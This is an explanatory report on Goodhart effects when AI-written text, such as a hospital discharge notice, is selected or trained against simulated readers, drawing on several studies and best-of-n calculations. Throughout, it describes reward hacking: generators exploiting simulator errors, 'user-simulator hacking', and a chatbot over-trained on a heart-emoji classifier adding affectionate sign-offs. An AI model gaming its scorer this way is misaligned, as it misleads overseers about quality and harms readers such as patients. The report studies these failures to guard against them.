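# Goodhart effects when AI-written text is optimized against a simulated reader

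## Simulated readers and why text chosen to satisfy them can fail

A reader simulator is a learned model that predicts how people will respond to a text. Researchers and companies have begun to use these models to check or choose AI-written text before anyone reads it, because simulating readers costs far less than studying real ones. But every simulator makes errors, and selecting the texts with the best predicted response tends to favor those the simulator overrates. A text can therefore pass the check and still fail with real readers. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

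This can happen with a hospital discharge notice, which tells a patient which tablets to take, which to stop and when to call a doctor. In *Enhancing Patient-Centric Communication*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025) asked a language model to answer as a patient with a given background, such as someone without a college degree, and to rate such a notice on a scale from "Very clear" to "Not clear at all". They wanted to compare the model's answers with people's. Suppose a hospital went further and had another AI model write a notice and redraft it until the simulated patient rated it "Very clear".

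Researchers have built such loops. *SimulatorArena* (2025) studies simulated users as stand-ins for real ones. In one task, a simulated user works on a document with an AI assistant and is prompted to end the conversation once satisfied with the result.

When the hospital's loop stops, the staff know only that the simulated patient gives the notice the top rating. Real patients might rate it lower, and even one who finds it very clear might not be able to name the tablet to stop.

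### The parts of the check

The generator is the AI model that writes the notices. The simulator score is the number that the reader simulator ("simulator" for short) gives a text, and a text passes when its score is above a threshold the hospital chose beforehand. The real response is what actual readers do, understand or feel after reading, which here is the rating real patients would give. The intended outcome is what the hospital wanted that response to indicate, which is that patients understand their treatment.

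The response is whatever the simulator predicts. If the hospital replaces the clarity rating with a short quiz, the quiz answers become the response, but the intended outcome is still for the patient to take the right tablets at home a week later.

Simulators take several forms. Ma and colleagues changed only the prompt of an existing language model. In *KnowledgeGain*, Soós, Jiang and Wu (2026) built a simulator for science news that answers comprehension questions before and after processing an article. The score is the share of correct answers afterwards minus the share before. A reward model is a network trained, usually on people's choices between two texts, to predict human approval as one number. An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to grade text, and it simulates a reader only when its grade stands in for readers' response. A judge that compares a notice with the patient's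 prescription is checking accuracy, not simulating a reader.

These scores do not share a scale. A researcher can compare a predicted share of correct quiz answers directly with the share that real readers achieve, but cannot do this with a reward model's score. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that choices between pairs of texts fix only the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score would fit the same choices equally well. Overstatement is the simulator score of the chosen text minus its real response, so researchers can compute it only when both are on the same scale.

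### Training, model families and KL divergence

Generators and most simulators are language models, which developers train in stages. In pretraining, the model learns from a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set, such as notices by good medical writers, so the model learns to write like them. Reinforcement learning trains the model without needing example answers: the model writes a text, a scorer gives it a number, and training makes high-scoring texts more probable.

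Liu and colleagues describe the usual training sequence as pretraining, fine-tuning on human demonstrations, training a reward model on people's choices, and reinforcement learning against that reward model. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use "post-training" to mean techniques developers apply after the initial training.

A model family is a group of models with a common origin, typically the same developer, the same design and nearly the same pretraining text. For example, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton started both their text-writing models and their reward models from OpenAI's GPT-3 series. Related models can make shared errors, meaning they err on the same text in the same direction.

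Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far training has moved a model from its starting point. To compute it, one samples texts from the trained model, divides each text's probability under that model by its probability under the starting model, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. An unchanged model has a divergence of zero. If training confines a model to one tenth of its former output without changing the proportions within that tenth, every remaining text becomes ten times as probable, and the divergence is the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3.

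Developers often build this quantity into reinforcement learning as a brake. In the version that Liu and colleagues set out, training maximizes

average score − τ × KL divergence,

where τ is a positive number that sets the strength of the brake. The penalty keeps the generator near text of the kind it wrote before, where the scorer is more likely to be reliable. It limits distance only. Gao and colleagues point out that a small, well-aimed change can alter a model's behavior substantially, while other changes add divergence and leave the score where it was.

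### Three uses, in order of search pressure

Search pressure is how strongly someone selects or trains text for a high simulator score. It is usually lowest when the simulator is a pass/fail filter. The generator writes a draft, the simulator scores it, and staff drop it if the score is too low. A team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison plans to use AI personas this way to screen large numbers of public health messages before testing them on people. There are also commercial services. The head of one, Electric Twin, told the trade publication Digiday that its clients include British print and broadcast companies and that publishers can use it to test campaigns before launch.

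A filter applies more optimization pressure when it rejects a larger share of drafts. A threshold that nine in ten drafts pass barely changes what readers get, whereas finding a draft that passes a threshold only one in fifty can meet takes a demanding search. Redrafting until the text passes is also a search, so the record of the check should include the number of failed attempts. If the generator receives the simulator's complaints, it also tailors each new draft to whatever the simulator reacts to, and the pressure rises faster than one would expect from the number of drafts.

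The second use is best-of-n, in which the generator writes n candidate notices and the hospital keeps the one with the highest simulator score. The generator does not change, so the chosen notice is always one it could have written on a first attempt, though with a large n it may be a very unusual one.

Optimization pressure is typically highest when the score becomes a training signal. Reinforcement learning changes the generator, so after many updates it can write texts it would almost never have produced before. Lin and Tomlin (2025), in *User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction*, argue that such training puts pressure on any unrealistic trait of a simulated person. Their example is a simulated student who immediately understands every explanation. A tutor model trained with this student is rewarded for any explanation, so the training doesn't push it toward good ones. *LOGIGEN*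 (2026), a study of training AI agents on generated tasks, calls this danger "user-simulator hacking".

The order is a rule of thumb. A very large best-of-n search can apply more optimization pressure than a brief training run, and some projects fall in between. For example, Soós and colleagues used simulated learning gains to choose articles for a fine-tuning set, so the simulator influenced the generator through its training data without serving as its reward.

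### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about British monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it for control. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) attributes the more familiar wording, about a measure that becomes a target, to Strathern in 1997. It also retells a well-known case from colonial Hanoi, where the authorities paid a bounty for rat tails, and rat catchers cut off the tails and let the rats go to breed.

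Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, describe how optimizing a proxy, the measurable stand-in for a goal, typically improves results on the goal at first, but past some point makes them worse. For simulated readers, overoptimization is that later stage, in which the simulator's score rises while real readers' responses get worse.

Further optimization against a simulated reader can stop helping without making the text worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Overoptimization can also occur without training. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists selection among finished outputs as one of the settings where it occurs.

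Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which the link between proxy and goal can break.

| Variant | What happens | Example with readers |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Picking the highest scores also picks the luckiest errors. | Of twenty drafts, the one with the top score is probably one that the simulator happened to overrate. |
| Extremal | The search reaches texts unlike those on which the score and the response went together. | A simulator that learned from ordinary notices gives its best score to a draft made up entirely of three-word sentences, which patients cannot piece together. |
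| Causal | Someone raises the score by a route that does not lead to the goal. | Clear notices often open with a summary box, so the hospital adds a box to a muddled notice, and the score rises while the notice stays muddled. |
| Adversarial | An agent with goals of its own works on the measure. | A contractor who earns a fee for every pass learns which phrases the simulator overrates and fills the notices with them. |

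Selection alone is enough to produce the regressional and extremal variants. Manheim and Garrabrant's basic model is a filter that accepts whatever scores at or above a threshold. Regressional error is easier to anticipate than extremal error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference to that between interpolation and extrapolation. Noise of a known size can be corrected for within a familiar range, but a sharp change outside that range is hard to predict. Regressional error also does less damage. Gao and colleagues show that, under simple assumptions about the noise, the goal keeps improving as the proxy rises, but by less than the proxy does.

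The essay *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the label "regressional" does not feel like what the original law was about, and that "adversarial" is too broad to be of much use. The first objection matters little to a hospital, which sends out an overrated notice whatever the effect is called. The second is stronger, since Manheim and Garrabrant themselves describe adversaries as working through the other mechanisms. "Adversarial" identifies who applies the pressure, but one of the other three labels is still needed to explain how the score diverged from the response. Reinforcement learning puts the generator in the contractor's position, with the simulator score as its reward.

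In all four cases, the text may score higher with the simulator because of the simulator's errors, not because real readers respond better to it, which the field calls exploitation.

### Wrong prediction, or wrong response

Suppose the simulator predicts that 90 of 100 patients will rate the finished notice "Very clear", and the hospital then shows it to 100 patients. If only 60 choose that rating, the overstatement is 30 points. If 90 choose it but only 55 can say which tablet to stop, the overstatement is zero. The prediction was accurate, but the hospital had chosen to predict a rating that was a poor sign of understanding.

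People often mix up these two failures because both leave patients confused by a notice that passed. Lin and Tomlin's student illustrates a wrong prediction, since a real beginner would not have understood so quickly. *DischargeBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI discharge educators on simulated patients, illustrates a wrong response. It describes a patient with low health literacy as hiding confusion by nodding or agreeing. A simulator that reproduces the nod is accurate, but a hospital that counts nods as understanding will still be wrong about what its patients understand.

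In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) similarly separate flaws in human feedback from flaws in the reward model that learns to predict it. They note that a generator can exploit the gap between what is good and what people rate as good.

If the simulator predicts the response wrongly, the hospital can improve it, search less hard, or score the final text with a held-out simulator, which is kept out of selection and training and used only for testing. None of this helps if the hospital chose the wrong response to predict. A perfect simulator of clarity ratings would lead the generator to notices that feel clear, whether or not patients learn anything from them, and a held-out simulator of the same ratings would also score those notices highly. Even a trial with real patients would miss the problem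 if they only rated the notice's clarity. The hospital needs to compare the simulator score with the real response, and the real response with more direct evidence of the outcome.

Ma and colleagues' questionnaire allows the second comparison, because eight of its questions test whether readers can extract information from the notice and two ask how easy they found it. Predicted quiz answers are a closer measure of understanding than predicted ratings. But Soós and colleagues warn that optimizing for learning gains could favor articles that make the questions easy to answer and leave out nuance and scientific caution. They also warn that stronger optimization could fit the text too closely to the questions or to quirks of the simulator. If the text fit the questions too closely, real readers would answer correctly but understand little of the science, and if it fit the simulator's quirks,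 they would not even answer correctly.

A quiz can also make the prediction harder. A language model may use medical information from its training to answer questions whose answers the notice doesn't make clear, so a hospital that switches from ratings to a quiz has to measure its simulator's error again.

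## Building a simulated reader and measuring its error

The quickest way to build a reader simulator is to prompt a language model to play the reader. A team can then add personas, fine-tune the model on what real people wrote, or instead train a classifier on recorded reactions. These options need more data about real readers, and each has its own errors, so a team has to measure the error of whichever simulator it builds.

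### Four kinds of simulator

A prompted simulator needs only a description of the readers. Its most common fault is to overestimate how much those readers understand. When Soós and colleagues had a language model answer comprehension questions about science directly, it got 91.6% right and never chose "I do not know". The students it stood in for got 35.2% right and chose "I do not know" 24.1% of the time.

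A role-playing model also reacts to text differently from people. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) prompted GPT-4o to edit summaries for a given audience and compared its edits with those of 30 people. When the audience was children, the model's versions averaged 157 tokens and the people's averaged 88. The simulated and human experiments also gave different results for software that learns an editor's preferences. Two methods beat a plain baseline after one round with simulated editors, but only one method improved over repeated rounds with people. Gröner and Chiou distrust even that improvement because the people in that group mostly just deleted sentences. Each human group had only 8 to 13 people.

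Personas are the usual remedy, but writing one requires some knowledge of how readers differ, and a persona can make a simulator worse. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, tested one on tau-bench, a benchmark in which a simulated customer asks an AI agent for help with an order or a flight. Their persona prompt told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration after errors. The share of polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But the share of turns expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%, and overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point index. The trial covered only 50 tasks and one prompt, so it doesn't rule out that a better persona would help.

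A fine-tuned simulator needs a large set of human utterances, preferably from people in the same situation as the future readers. Zhou and colleagues tested four models that other teams had fine-tuned to imitate users or human style. These scored between 46.9 and 67.2 on the index, while the best general-purpose model scored 76.0 and groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. One of the four, UserLM-8B, was meant to play the customer but sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. Zhou and colleagues attribute these models' low success rates to trouble following complex role-play instructions. Three of the four are small, and none had been trained on tau-bench customers, so the result is weak evidence against fine-tuning. Google researchers fine-tuned a simulator on conversations from the setting they were studying, and it did better, as described below.

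The fourth option is a classifier that estimates the probability of one recorded reaction, without imitating a reader. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, built one at Meta to predict whether a chatbot reply would receive a heart emoji. People gave hearts to about 0.1% of replies, so the team needed a lot of traffic. It assembled a million examples and raised the share with hearts to 10%. A classifier trained on such a mix gives probabilities that fit the mix, so an output of 10% corresponds to a live rate of about 0.1%. Anyone computing an overstatement has to convert the scores to live rates first.

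Across ten versions of the chatbot, the Meta classifier's average score on 10,000 fixed prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in the live rate of hearts. However, the classifier also learned patterns that go with hearts but that the company didn't want. People rarely give a heart to a refusal, so the classifier sometimes gave lower scores to correct refusals, and filtering the training data barely helped. People also tend to use hearts to end a conversation warmly, and when the company trained a chatbot too hard against the classifier, the chatbot began adding closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!".

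### The KnowledgeGain simulator

Soós and colleagues combined several of these ideas in their simulator for science news. They first ran a study with 30 science and engineering undergraduates and 30 research topics. Each topic came as a paper's abstract, a professional news article and a post or thread from X, and each student read one of the three. The students answered the same six questions before and after reading, and could not look back at the text. Two questions were true or false, two were multiple-choice questions about facts, and two required an inference. Students could answer "I do not know" to any of them.

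The students' scores rose by about 59 points with news articles, 54 with abstracts and 27 with posts. The simulator then had to reproduce these answers using GPT-4o-mini, a small general-purpose model, without further training. The simulator has five main parts.

**Persona mixture.** The researchers sorted the students into five types by how they answered, ignoring age, sex and background. The simulator draws readers of each type in fixed proportions, which in a population of 30 gives eight heavy abstainers, eight cautious gist readers, seven average gist readers, four overconfident misreaders and three confident guessers. To simulate a heavy abstainer, the researchers told the model to choose "I do not know" unless the answer is instantly obvious. For an average gist reader, they told it that one key detail often gets corrupted in memory, such as whether something increased or decreased.

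A language model with access to the article can look up every answer, which the students could not do. The simulator therefore first writes two short memory traces, each a version of what the reader might remember, and gives each a probability. The program draws one according to these probabilities, and the model answers from that trace alone.

The simulator can answer "I do not know", as the students could. Before reading, it judges whether a question feels familiar to the persona and abstains immediately if it doesn't. An abstention earns no marks, but the researchers count it separately from a wrong answer because teaching a reader something new is different from correcting a false belief.

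**Verbalized probabilities.** The model writes out a probability for each option, and the program draws an answer at random from those probabilities. If the program always took the most probable option instead, 30 simulated readers that each gave the right option a 60% probability would all answer correctly. With random draws, about 12 of the 30 answer incorrectly.

**Calibration.** Finally, the researchers adjusted the simulator's settings to match the students' shares of correct, incorrect and "I do not know" answers. They measured the mismatch as the KL divergence of the simulated shares from the human ones, summed over topics and questions. They did this separately for answers given before reading and after reading each kind of text.

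Soós and colleagues added the parts one at a time to see which mattered. The table gives the shares of answers in percent, followed by two measures of divergence from the human answers, the first with all answers pooled and the second averaged over individual items.

| Version | Correct | Incorrect | "I do not know" | Pooled divergence | Item-level divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 35.2 | 40.7 | 24.1 | – | – |
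| Direct answers | 91.6 | 8.4 | 0.0 | 4.953 | 5.099 |
| + persona mixture | 90.2 | 9.8 | 0.0 | 4.897 | 4.975 |
| + memory trace | 77.6 | 22.4 | 0.0 | 4.613 | 4.183 |
| + "I do not know" | 52.9 | 8.5 | 38.6 | 0.381 | 3.653 |
| + verbalized probabilities | 38.2 | 31.0 | 30.8 | 0.023 | 1.934 |

Personas alone changed almost nothing. A model told to play a distracted student answers questions nearly as well as a model with no persona if it can still see the article.

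Most of the fall in pooled KL divergence, from 4.953 to 0.023, came from giving the simulated readers the option to answer "I do not know". KL divergence is infinite when a simulator never gives an answer that people do give. The published figures are consistent with a calculation that replaces the zero probability with about one in a billion, in which case the missing "I do not know" answers account for about 4.65 of the original 4.953. Even with the option, the simulated readers were not much like the students: 40.7% of the students' answers showed false beliefs, compared with 8.5% of the simulated readers' answers. Verbalized probabilities did the most to close that gap.

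Even in the final match, the simulator answered more accurately than the students before reading, and it abstained too often after reading posts from X. The personas, the tuning and the comparison all draw on the same study of 30 students, so the figure of 0.023 shows how well the simulator fits those students' answers. The fit would probably be worse for new readers or new topics.

### How a good average hides errors on single texts

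Pooling results across questions lets the simulator's errors cancel. Suppose a discharge notice comes with two questions, one about when to call a doctor and one about which tablet to stop. Among real patients, 90% answer the first correctly and 10% the second, but the simulator predicts the reverse. Real and simulated patients both average 50% correct, so the pooled divergence is zero, even though the divergence on each question is 0.8 × ln 9, or about 1.76. A hospital that trusted the simulator would rewrite the paragraph about when to call a doctor, which most patients already understand, instead of the one about which tablet to stop.

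The item-level divergence of 1.934 suggests that something like this happened in KnowledgeGain, but small samples alone can make the figure large. Only ten students answered each question after reading a given text. If one of them gave an answer that no simulated reader gave, the same one-in-a-billion replacement would add about 1.8 to that item's divergence.

Less fragile measures also show large errors. In the pooled totals, the simulated and human shares of correct answers differ by 3 percentage points. When Soós and colleagues averaged the absolute gaps, so that errors in opposite directions could not cancel, the difference was 33 points. Chance explains only part of this, because two random groups of ten readers would differ on a question by at most about 18 points on average. Verbalized probabilities reduced the pooled divergence to almost zero, but the correlation between simulated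 and human learning gains fell slightly, from 0.272 to 0.263.

How much a simulator's errors matter depends on the decision it informs. An editor who wants to know whether news articles teach more than social media posts needs only the averages, and errors on individual texts can cancel out over hundreds of texts. A hospital choosing among twenty drafts of one notice needs the simulator to rank those drafts correctly, so errors on individual drafts can lead it to pick a worse one. Soós and colleagues call their simulator a proxy for use during development because it predicted gains on single topics poorly in a later test with people.

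The Meta classifier's correlation of 0.95 needs the same caution, because it compares ten averages, each over 10,000 prompts. It is good evidence for deciding which version of a chatbot to release, but much weaker evidence for predicting which of two replies a person will like.

### Simulated and real customers on the same tasks

The largest direct comparison of simulated and real users comes from tau-bench. Its simulators talk to an agent rather than rate a finished text, so the numbers don't apply to a notice, but they do show how a role-playing model differs from people given the same instructions.

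Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 people in the United States to take the simulated customer's place on all 165 tasks, and ran 31 language models in the same role. The agent, which was always GPT-5.2, completed 63.6% of the tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, completing up to 77.8%, so a company that relied on the simulator with the highest result would have overestimated its agent's completion rate by about 14 percentage points. The agent did worse with the four fine-tuned models than with people.

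The conversations suggest why the general-purpose models made the agent's work easier. Real customers wrote very short messages in 29% of their turns, whereas GPT-4o did so in 1%. They gave a name and a postcode and waited for the next question. Simulated customers tended to give the details early, in full sentences, and stayed cooperative when the agent made a mistake. Text written to satisfy such a reader could require more patience than real readers have.

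Simulated users also gave the agent more favorable reviews. On a three-option scale of how human the agent seemed, GPT-5.1 rated it more than one point higher than people did. But GPT-5.1 was slightly harsher than people about whether the task had succeeded, so no single correction for leniency would fix both ratings.

The human baseline also has weaknesses. The participants were acting out a customer's problem, not dealing with one of their own. Zhou and colleagues also used a language model to screen out careless participants. In a check on 51 conversations, it rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher considered good, so the baseline depends partly on how a model classifies human behavior.

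In *Lost in Simulation* (ACL 2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues used the retail half of the same benchmark with GPT-4o as the agent. They first changed only the simulator, and the agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. A team that switched simulators between testing two agents could easily mistake a gap of that size for progress.

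They then chose 18 tasks for a study with people, three from each of six difficulty levels. A task's level was the agent's success rate over five simulated runs, from 0% to 100%, so the simulated average across levels was 50%. With participants in the United States, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time. The two averages differ by about 5 points, but the typical gap at a given level was 15.1 points. On tasks where the agent had always failed with the simulated customer, it succeeded with 30.8% of people. On tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs, it succeeded with 39.0%.

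Some of that pattern would appear even with a perfect simulator. Five failures in a row on a task may be bad luck, and the results would probably improve on a repeat with any customer. This is the regressional effect again, caused here by sorting tasks by a noisy score. It explains less of the 21-point error at the 60% level, because 60% is not an extreme score, though each level contained only three tasks.

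The error also depended on who the customer was. The typical gap was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English, at 39.4% against 50.6%. Among people aged 18 to 34, the gap was 18.9 points for Indian participants and 13.0 for speakers of Standard American English. Seshadri and colleagues found that telling the simulated customer to be less polite reduced the gap for some of the worst-served groups, so prompts can help when a team knows which error it is correcting. A hospital that checks its simulator only against an average patient wouldn't find these errors, so it needs enough real readers from each group that will receive the notice.

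### Reactions to something unfamiliar

A simulator may match people on the material it learned from because it has memorized how they usually behave. Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) designed a test for this at Google in *ConvApparel*. They collected 4,146 shopping conversations between 897 people and two AI assistants, a helpful one and one that misread keywords, dwelt on trivia and searched a deliberately degraded catalog. People's reported frustration rose from 0.06 with the good assistant to 0.16 with the bad one, and their satisfaction fell from 0.38 to 0.23.

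The researchers compared a prompted simulator with two that used human data. One looked up the three most similar human conversations at each turn and used them as examples. The other was Gemini 2.5 Flash, fine-tuned on the conversations. For the test, both were given only human conversations with the good assistant, then paired with the bad one. They expressed more frustration, asked more clarifying questions and accepted fewer recommendations, as people had. The prompted simulator remained "unnaturally polite and patient", as Meshi and Goldman (2026) put it in a shorter account of *ConvApparel*.

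This is the best evidence here that human data teaches a simulator something more general than the average conversation, but it covers only one kind of bad assistant in one shop. The researchers also used an LLM judge to estimate the simulators' frustration. The judge's ratings agreed only weakly with the shoppers' own reports, with a rank correlation of about 0.17, and human outsiders who read the transcripts did no better. The judge and the outsiders agreed with each other much more, at 0.58 for satisfaction. Outside raters can agree with each other and still misjudge what readers think, as a hospital's nurses might if asked to guess how clear patients find a notice.

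None of the simulators passed for human. A classifier trained to tell simulated conversations from real ones was right 99% of the time, and even one that looked only at single words and word pairs reached 92%. This matters less for a reader simulator, which has to predict a person's response but doesn't have to write like that person. A simulator with flawless grammar could still correctly predict which sentence confuses people, and one that writes like a human could get it wrong, so a test of human likeness can't replace a test of prediction.

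The design is easy to apply to written text. A hospital can calibrate its simulated patient on good notices, then test it on notices that give the instructions out of order or omit the key tablet, and compare its reactions with those of real patients. If it still gives the flawed notices the top rating, it agreed with patients on the good ones mostly because it rates notices highly by default.

### Why accuracy on ordinary text is not enough

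Even a simulator that can tell good ordinary texts from bad ones can fail on the texts a search finds. Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) showed this for single sentences in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*. They asked 100 native English speakers which of two eight-word sentences they would be more likely to come across. Nine language models, ranging from a simple table of word pairs to GPT-2, also chose between the sentences by assigning each one a probability.

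On random pairs of sentences from Reddit, the nine models predicted people's choices about equally well. The table of word pairs did as well as the neural networks because nearly any model can tell a common sentence from an odd one. These results therefore gave no clear reason to choose one model over another as the simulated reader.

The researchers then searched for sentences on which two models disagreed. A program started with a natural sentence and replaced words to lower its probability under one model without lowering it under the other. For example, it changed "Luke has a ton of experience with winning" to "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys". The new sentence was much less probable than the original under GPT-2, but at least as probable under another model, ELECTRA.

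People then chose between natural sentences and their altered versions, and systematically preferred the natural ones. Each of the nine models predicted these choices less accurately than chance on the pairs where it had accepted the altered sentence. The models were not worse than chance in general. The test included only pairs on which the model did not prefer the original, so every reader who preferred the original counted against it. The experiment shows how easily a search can find a model's errors among sentences the model accepts.

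The search also applied fairly weak optimization pressure. People were consulted only after it had finished, and unlike reinforcement learning, it only had to keep the accepting model's score from falling, not raise it.

These models belong to the GPT-2 generation, and no one appears to have directly repeated the work with current models. More recent research addresses parts of the question, and some of it is encouraging. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, tested people and many language models on garden-path sentences, which lead a reader into a wrong first interpretation. Both people and models struggled with specific kinds of complexity, and some models' results correlated highly with people's.

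Other results suggest that a more capable model is not always a better simulator. In *Language Models Largely Exhibit Human-like Constituent Ordering Preferences* (2025), 126 native speakers judged which of two word orders sounded more natural. The GPT-2 models and OLMo 7B matched their judgments best, and instruction tuning often made a model match them less well. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) ranked seven sentence structures by their difficulty for people and for models. The rankings differed mainly because garden-path sentences stood out as harder for the models than the other structures, and a simulator with the same pattern would lead a writer to fix the wrong sentences.

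The most recent study, *LitArc-Bench* (Su, Wei and colleagues, 2026), tests whole passages. Its 81 adult participants read literary excerpts in Chinese, stopping at seven points to rate their feelings. Three models, including GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 4.8, gave ratings at the same points without seeing what came next. The researchers also built a predictor that never saw the excerpt and used only the average rating at the same point in other texts. For arousal (how stirred up readers felt), this predictor correlated with the human ratings at 0.470, while a typical reader's ratings correlated with those of the other readers at only 0.274. A simulator's correlation with human ratings may therefore look impressive without depending on the text, so a team should run a baseline of this kind before concluding that its simulator understands the text.

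The models picked up more than the general trend, since their predictions for an excerpt matched the human response to that excerpt better than the responses to the 38 others. But when readers' feelings moved clearly against the usual trend, the models predicted whether arousal and sense of control would rise or fall only 53% to 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They predicted whether the feeling would become more or less pleasant 69% to 76% of the time. The models also followed the rise and fall of feeling but placed it at the wrong level on the scale. A pass depends on the level, so a simulator that ranks texts correctly can still pass notices that readers would rate below the threshold.

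These passages were ordinary literature, not text written to score well with a model. To learn how its simulator behaves under search, a hospital has to include altered notices that the simulator still accepts and collect patients' answers to them. It should also be careful about letting a language model clean up that test set. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) reports that when language models replace people in deciding which test sentences are valid, the resulting tests become easier for language models. If a model discards every notice whose human ratings it marks as wrong, it may remove the ones on which the simulator fails.

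## Choosing how hard to search against the simulator

Searching through more drafts makes it more likely that one of them is clear, but also that the simulator overrates an unclear one. How many drafts a hospital should try depends on which effect is stronger, and that depends on how the simulator's errors are distributed.

### What best-of-n selects

The simulator score of a draft, U, has two parts:

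U = V + E,

where V is the real response and E is the simulator's error. E is positive when the simulator overrates a draft, so for the chosen draft it equals the overstatement. Best-of-n keeps the draft with the highest U, and the score alone doesn't show how much of U is V and how much is E.

In the simplest case, V and E are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Their variances add, so U has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.77 on average, and the highest of 1,000 is 3.24. Multiplying by 1.41 gives an expected winning score of about 2.50 with 16 drafts and 4.58 with 1,000. Because V and E vary equally, each accounts for half of any given score on average. The expected real response to the winner is therefore about 1.25 with 16 drafts and 2.29 with 1,000, and the score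 overstates it by the same amount.

Suppose that 60% of patients would rate an average draft "Very clear", and that one unit on this scale is 5 percentage points. With 16 drafts, the simulator predicts that 72.5% will rate the winner "Very clear", but only about 66% do. With 1,000 drafts, it predicts 83% and about 71% do. If the hospital set its pass mark at 70%, the typical winner of 16 would pass based on the simulator's prediction but fall short with actual patients.

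For large n, the expected highest draw is close to the square root of 2 log n, where log is the natural logarithm. The score, the real response and the overstatement all grow in proportion to it, so they grow slowly. Searching 1,000 drafts takes about 62 times as much computation as searching 16, but does not quite double any of the three. The approximation is poor for small searches (it gives 2.35 for 16 draws, where the exact figure is 1.77), so exact values are better there.

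*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this overstatement to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. In the normal case, the curse makes the score misleading but does not make further search harmful.

Gao and colleagues show that when V and E are independent and normal, the share of a score's excess over the average that is real is Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E)). If the hospital knows both variances, it can use this to correct the winning score. In the example, the correction would halve the excess over the 60% average, lowering the score from 72.5% to about 66%. The same correction applies whether the winner came from 16 drafts or 1,000. It fails for drafts whose errors don't fit these assumptions, and a large search is more likely to reach such drafts.

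The rule also shows why a high winning score doesn't mean a simulator is good. If the variance of the error rises from 1 to 4, the expected score of the best of 16 drafts rises from 2.50 to 3.95, but the expected real response to it falls from 1.25 to 0.79, so a hospital that compared these two simulators by their winning scores would pick the worse one.

Some errors in a simulator's scores do not affect which text is chosen. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that exceeds the true value by the same constant on every text. Such a score ranks texts perfectly, so best-of-n works as well as it would with the true value. If a simulator overrates every notice by 15 points, the clearest draft still gets the highest score.

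### When more search stops helping

In the normal case, the real response improves without limit because very large errors are so rare. A draft can reach a score of 10 with a real response of 5 and an error of 5, or with a real response of 0 and an error of 10. Under the normal distribution, the first combination is about 70 billion times as likely as the second, so high scores nearly always come with a good real response.

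That changes if the simulator occasionally makes a very large error. Suppose one draft in 1,000 contains a quirk, such as a particular reassuring phrase, that adds 20 to its score and does nothing for patients. Any draft with the quirk then beats every draft without it. The table compares the real response to the winning draft with and without such a quirk.

| Drafts | Score without quirk | Real response without quirk | Real response with quirk |
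|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.23 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.61 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.97 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 1.06 |

With 16 drafts the quirk almost never appears, so a hospital that tested its procedure with 16 would find nothing wrong. With 1,000 drafts it appears in 63% of searches, and the selected draft is worse than the one selected from 16. With 10,000 the selected draft is slightly better than with 1,000, because there are about ten drafts with the quirk to choose from.

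A distribution is heavy-tailed when the probability of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential as the value rises. If the simulator's error is heavy-tailed, a harder search keeps finding rarer texts with larger errors, so the real response does not recover. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove this for a filter that accepts any text scoring above a threshold, assuming that the error is independent of the real response and has a sufficiently heavier tail. As the threshold rises, the average real response to accepted texts falls back to that of unselected texts. If the error is still independent but has a light enough tail, and the real response has no upper limit, the average real response grows without limit.

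They also show that the KL penalty used in reinforcement learning does not protect against heavy-tailed error. A generator can write as before nearly all the time but very occasionally produce a text with a score that is far too high. Its average score can then be arbitrarily high while the KL divergence stays close to zero and the texts are no better for readers.

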